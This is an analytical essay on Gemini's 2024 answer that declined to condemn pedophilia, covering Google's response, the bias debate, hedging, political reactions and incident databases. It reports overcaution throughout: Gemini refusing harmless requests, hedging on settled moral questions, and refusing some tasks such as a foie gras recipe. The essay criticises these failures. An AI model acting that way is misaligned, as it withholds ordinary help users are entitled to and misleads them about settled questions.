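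*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Scherrer and colleagues partly guard against this problem by using six question forms, but the problem is still a good reason not to read a firm moral position into any single reply, including Gemini's.

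### Written rules and models in 2026

On its approach page, Google now distinguishes some contested questions from settled ones. If a user asks whether North or South Dakota is better, Gemini should explain that people differ. If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain that the claim is false, then mention some popular arguments for it. But the page has no example of a moral question with a settled answer. It also says Gemini should give a range of views when a user asks for an "opinion" without sharing their own. The question of whether pedophilia is wrong could fall under that rule, and Google should add an example to exclude it.

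OpenAI and Anthropic have moved toward explaining the reasons for their rules. A major revision in October 2026 to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, removed much of the detailed style guidance and left more to the model's judgment. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. This approach could help prevent the failure in McCormick's second exchange, because a model that has learned why generalizing about groups is harmful is more likely to recognize when the usual warning is out of place.

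Nobody appears to have published a test of current chatbots on McCormick's question. In the closest experiment, published in September 2026, Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about a topic, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted any answer that took no position as a refusal, which would have included Gemini's first reply to McCormick.

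Gemma, the Google model tested, refused to answer any user about abortion. On Nazism and climate change, five of the six systems kept their positions whatever the user's politics. The exception seems to have been xAI's Grok, which conceded the most to climate skeptics. The result doesn't show how the Gemini app would answer McCormick today, because Gemma is a separate family of models from Gemini, and "Nazism", unlike "pedophilia", has no clinical meaning that could confuse the question.

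## Google's response and the arguments that followed

Google and its leaders commented on Gemini's faults several times between 23 February and 2 March 2024, but only one comment was specifically about McCormick's screenshots.

### Google's statements

Google published its first long explanation on 23 February, the day McCormick asked the question. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) covered only the pictures. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. This second fault seems similar to treating a settled moral question as a controversy, but Raghavan did not apply his explanation to Gemini's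 text answers. He only warned that Gemini could be unreliable on "hot-button topics" and recommended Google Search for those.

The next day a Google spokesperson told Fox News that the answer on pedophilia was "appalling and inappropriate" and promised an update so that Gemini "no longer shows the response". OutKick received the same statement. The spokesperson did not say what was wrong with the answer. Google may have objected to the lack of a verdict, to the term "minor-attracted person" or to the flat "no" about evil, and each would need a different correction.

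Fox also asked about Gemini's failure to say whether Stalin or Libs of TikTok had done more harm. The spokesperson said that Gemini "may not always be reliable", that the response "got it wrong" and that Google was still improving its systems. The first phrase repeats a sentence from Raghavan's post word for word. Google therefore used stock language for the Stalin reply, after giving the pedophilia reply new language and a specific promise. Google was probably responding to how bad each reply sounded, because the Stalin reply was the worse mistake in substance. The Stalin question is easy on any reading, whereas "pedophilia" has a clinical meaning that Gemini described fairly accurately.

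Mowshowitz wrote a few days later that Google had not commented on any of the text problems. This was wrong, because Google had given statements to Fox, although it had not published an explanation of the problems.

On 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo about "problematic text and image responses". *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) printed it in full. Pichai wrote that some responses had offended users and "shown bias", and promised to review what had happened and fix it "at scale". He planned structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, more evaluation and red-teaming (having people try to provoke bad answers before users do), and unspecified "technical recommendations". The memo does not mention any particular reply, so it covers the pedophilia answer only by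 implication.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin was more candid at an event for AI developers on 2 March. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company still did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended this. In a machine-made transcript, *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (2024), he also says the app should now be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. He did not say how Google measured this or whether McCormick's question was among the test cases.

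### What Google promised and what changed

Gemini's replies to some questions changed. Within days, Fox, on its second try, and the Daily Mail got replies that condemned pedophilia more plainly than the one in McCormick's screenshots. The change was sharper for a question comparing Elon Musk and Hitler. On 25 February, Nate Silver posted the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" Jewish Business News (2024) quotes Gemini as answering that "there is no right or wrong answer". When Business Insider tried the same prompt, in a story carried by Entrepreneur, Gemini called the comparison "inaccurate and grossly inappropriate".

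Google never disclosed what the promised update was, when it took effect or what Pichai's review found. This matters because there are very different ways to stop Gemini from showing a response.

The quickest fix is a filter, which checks the user's question or the model's draft reply and shows a stock refusal if it finds a match. Google could add one in hours, but the model itself would not change, so someone who reworded the question as "Is it bad to be a pedophile?" might still get the old answer. A broader filter would catch more rewordings, but it would also block questions from a parent asking about warning signs, or from a man who is afraid he might abuse a child and wants to find a therapist.

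The slower way is to change how the model answers a whole class of questions. Google could write new example answers that begin with a verdict when the moral question is settled, revise the instructions for its raters, and retrain the model. This could also improve replies to questions that nobody has complained about yet. But the model might become too blunt on questions where people really disagree, so Google would have to test it on many other topics before releasing it.

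Questions that never went viral make it easy to tell a narrow fix from a broader one. If only the famous question gets a better answer, the fix was narrow. Mowshowitz asked Gemini that week whether it is right or wrong to tell the truth, and Gemini called this complex too, so correcting one reply would not be enough to fix the hedging.

In Fox's second retest, Gemini began by apologizing for not being able to answer, but this is weak evidence of a filter. Gemini's reply about Stalin, which Sean Davis had posted on 23 February, began with the same apology, so Gemini was already using it before Google promised any update. A filter would also normally have ended the reply after the apology, but the reply to Fox went on to condemn pedophilia.

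### The charge of political bias

OutKick accused Google of "treating pedophiles like a protected class", and The Washington Times wrote of Gemini's "apologist stance on pedophiles". Criticism also came from outside the conservative press. *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, published by the consumer technology site BGR, said there was no excuse for refusing to say that pedophilia is bad and asked when Google had become so poor at "the easy things".

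Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, made a broader argument based on other replies, such as Gemini's refusals to help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels. He saw a consistent viewpoint in such refusals and blamed Google's culture. He called for the company to remove Pichai, as well as employees who wanted to use its power for a political program.

There is decent evidence that Gemini leaned left, including Brin's admission. The best evidence comes from pairs of requests that differ only in which side they ask Gemini to argue. The journalist Tim Carney found that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family, a difference that general caution can't explain.

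The pedophilia answer is much weaker evidence, because it has no such pair. Condemning child abuse is not a conservative position, and Google disowned the answer within a day. The parts that sound progressive are the term "minor-attracted person" and the warning about stigma. Gemini may also have objected to the word "evil" regardless of the subject. *Google Gemini AI Accused of Ideological Bias and Misinformation in Content Moderation* (2024), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects headlines reporting that Gemini said it was "harmful and misleading" to call communism evil. Critics took that as left-wing bias too. Asking whether fascists are evil would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, since a model with a left-wing bias should answer yes and a model that avoids the word should object again.

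Brin's main defense was that any text model, including ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, will produce strange and apparently far-left replies if people test it hard enough. That may be true, but it does not excuse this case, because McCormick asked only a three-word question.

Accusations of political bias have continued since the incident. In March 2026, Fox News reported that the author Wynton Hall had used Gemini's research function and concluded that AI tools have a deep bias against conservatives. Gemini had flagged Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn and Tom Cotton, for their positions on transgender issues.

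### Hedging as an answer

In Mowshowitz's view, a chatbot that refuses to answer, or replies that there is no definitive answer, still conveys something to the user. If Gemini can't say whether Hitler did more harm than some jokes on the internet, its answer implies that the two are close. This objection does not depend on Google's politics.

Mowshowitz understands why companies hedge, since people also attack them for the verdicts their chatbots give. Correcting individual replies creates another problem, because once Gemini calls the Musk–Hitler comparison offensive, users can reasonably ask why it withholds a verdict on other questions. Mowshowitz suggests it would be somewhat better for the chatbot to say bluntly that value judgments are not its role, and to say this in response to every question, however silly.

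That policy would be consistent, but it would make the pedophilia answer worse. A user who asked whether it is wrong to abuse a child would get no verdict, and explaining that the chatbot never gives verdicts would do little to reassure them.

The best reply to Mowshowitz's argument is that hedging is often correct. Thoughtful people disagree about abortion, for example, and a survey of their views implies nothing false about it. His argument works only where nearly everyone agrees, as they do about the abuse of children.

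### The defense of this answer

Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the pedophilia answer "totally reasonable", because it separated attraction from action, and thinks that posts seen by millions misrepresented it. For most of the answer, this defense is consistent with Mowshowitz's objection to hedging, since the answer made definite claims and research supports most of them. But the defense fails for the first sentence, that the question "goes beyond a simple yes or no", which is the kind of equivocation Mowshowitz criticizes elsewhere.

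Mowshowitz also argues that outrage over answers like this one led Google to make Gemini refuse more questions. Google does have an incentive to do so, because a dull refusal would usually hurt it less than a careful answer that someone could crop. But Mowshowitz doesn't give a count of refusals before and after the outrage, and Raghavan's post shows that at least the image tool was already overcautious.

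Gemini's refusals also drew criticism. In a letter of 28 February, the Montana Department of Justice (2024) complained that Gemini had refused to say whether Hamas is a terrorist organization or to provide information about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Dan Pulcrano wondered in the San Jose Inside column how objective the chatbot was in the first place if Google could promise Fox a new answer within a day and staff could evidently make its replies "more Fox News-friendly". But Gemini's moral answers had never been untouched, since Google had already shaped them through example replies and instructions to raters. Pulcrano is right to be uneasy about a company changing a moral answer under pressure from the press without explaining the change, and would be just as right if the pressure had come from the left.

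Pulcrano also asked ChatGPT some moral questions. According to ChatGPT's own summary of its answers, white lies and whether husbands should wash dishes both depended on circumstances, but it answered "Is murder unethical?" with "Yes, murder is unethical". So a chatbot of early 2024 could answer a moral question plainly, but murder is an easier case than pedophilia because the word already means a wrongful killing and has no separate medical sense.

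### A tuning error

Reed Albergotti, who edits technology coverage at the news site Semafor, wrote that the affair "isn't really about bias" and that Google had made technical errors while fine-tuning its models. Albergotti argued that nobody at Google had wanted Gemini to treat Musk and Hitler as morally equivalent, and that the company had made mistakes in trying to reduce bias and had rushed the product out to keep up with competitors. Albergotti thought the mistakes were fixable but that the damage to Google's reputation might be harder to repair.

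This is the most plausible account of Google's intentions, and it fits Brin's remark that poor testing was mostly to blame for the images. But it separates technical error from bias too sharply. Deciding which questions count as controversial is a value judgment, even when an engineer makes it by writing training examples. If those examples lean one way, the model can too, even if no one planned it.

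Albergotti also attributes the fault to both fine-tuning and the "software guardrails" on top of the model. A guardrail error is usually quicker to fix than a training error, so "fixable" is less reassuring if the fault lay in the training.

Silver was harsher about the images. In a post quoted by Stratechery, he argued that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that requests for Vikings were the base case. He thought the more important question was how such a large company had approved the product. Google could ask the same about Gemini's answer to McCormick, whose question should have been on any list of sensitive test prompts.

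How hard the problem is to fix depends on how reliable the system must be. Mowshowitz, writing mainly about images, thought that a system that gets about 99% of cases right would not be very hard to build, but that 99.99% would be extremely hard. If users asked a million sensitive questions, the app would still give 10,000 bad replies at 99% and 100 at 99.99%, enough in either case for people to share screenshots of many failures.

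### Whether Google should shape moral judgment

Ross Douthat's New York Times column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024) was published the day after McCormick's question. Its argument covers text as well as images, though it does not mention the pedophilia answer. One of Douthat's examples is that Gemini refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras, yet treated cannibalism as an issue with many shades of gray.

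Douthat compares Google to an imagined "Truth Engine" that people rely on to answer any question. He takes seriously the relaxed view that people would abandon Google's search if it gave results like Gemini's, which much of the internet was already laughing at. He writes that whether this is enough depends on how AI develops. A slanted chatbot is a corporate blunder if chatbots remain a better kind of search, but if they become nearly godlike, as some of their builders expect, a few people at one company would have alarming power over what everyone believes.

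Thompson shares the concern about reach and thinks Google should help users make decisions instead of telling them what to think. Thompson's remedy is competition, including from open-source models that anyone can run and modify, so that nobody has to depend on Google's moral views.

This argument conflicts with the complaint that Gemini failed to condemn pedophilia. The people who complained wanted Google's chatbot to make a moral judgment, and they were right to want that. Google can't avoid responsibility by staying neutral, because neutrality on child abuse is also a moral position. A disclaimer doesn't remove that responsibility either. The Montana letter quotes a notice to new users that Gemini might give inappropriate information "that doesn't represent Google's views", but Google still chose the training that produced Gemini's answers.

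A chatbot could sensibly give a verdict on questions where nearly everyone agrees and set out the arguments on the rest. Someone still has to decide which questions belong in each group, and Douthat's concern about concentrated power applies to that decision. Publishing the rules would at least let outsiders dispute them.

### Whether officials cited the answer

Republican officials quickly took up the Gemini affair, but the pedophilia answer played little part in it. On 28 February Senator Josh Hawley called on Pichai to testify before Congress. The Office of Senator Hawley (2024) gave two examples, a picture of the pope as a black woman and a reply that there was "no definitive proof" of sexual violence by Hamas on October 7. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, wrote to Google the same day. His letter listed several images and text replies about Hamas, Tiananmen and the origin of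 COVID-19, but did not mention the pedophilia answer. Knudsen argued that Google might have misled consumers by promising accurate information, and asked it to describe its planned fixes in detail.

In early March Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Fox's story on the letter, reprinted by the Minster Community Post, mentions the pedophilia answer only in the reporter's background. The passage it quotes from Jordan is about whether the Biden White House had influenced Gemini's development. A year later, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, Jordan asked 16 companies for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating and suppressing content.

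In March 2024, JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, called for Google to be broken up (Fox Business, *Ohio senator demands Google 'breakup' amid Gemini debacle*). In June he joined Senators Cynthia Lummis and Mike Lee in a letter to Pichai, which they announced in *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024). In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Lummis, they criticized Google's "lack of a public statement" acknowledging the worrying text replies. The criticism was only partly fair, because Google had commented to Fox on two such replies, and Pichai's memo, which the senators cited, mentioned text. But Google had published nothing on text comparable to Raghavan's post on images.

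The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", gives three examples of biased AI without naming a company. The first is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* traces these pictures to Gemini and to Meta's image tool. The second is a model that would not make images celebrating white people's achievements. The third is a text reply that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. BGR had listed a similar reply among Gemini's faults in 2024. The order therefore includes at least one text reply of this kind, but not the pedophilia answer.

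The order might not have prevented that answer either. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A reply that was factually accurate and made no moral judgment could meet both requirements.

### How the incident databases filed it

Incident 645 in the AI Incident Database, *Seeming Pattern of Gemini Bias and Sociotechnical Training Failures Harm Google's Reputation*, groups Gemini's pictures and text replies together. Its 35 reports include the Fox and Daily Mail stories on the pedophilia answer. The database dates the incident to 21 February 2024, two days before McCormick asked the question. The editors note that the cases are distinct and that the main harm seems to have been to Google's reputation.

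An automatic classification in the entry puts the whole incident under "False or misleading information" and marks it as unintentional. That category fits the invented history in the pictures but fits the pedophilia answer poorly, because most of the answer's claims were true and its main fault was that it didn't condemn pedophilia.

The OECD's monitor, which also classifies by machine, is less reliable. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Gemini AI Generates Biased and Offensive Outputs* (2024) lists the refusal to condemn pedophilia and describes Gemini as "equating Elon Musk with Hitler". Gemini had declined to rank them, which is also bad but is not the same as equating them. In its entry on the communism replies, the monitor labels most of the articles as reporting an "incident", meaning actual harm, but labels one a "hazard", meaning that harm was only possible.
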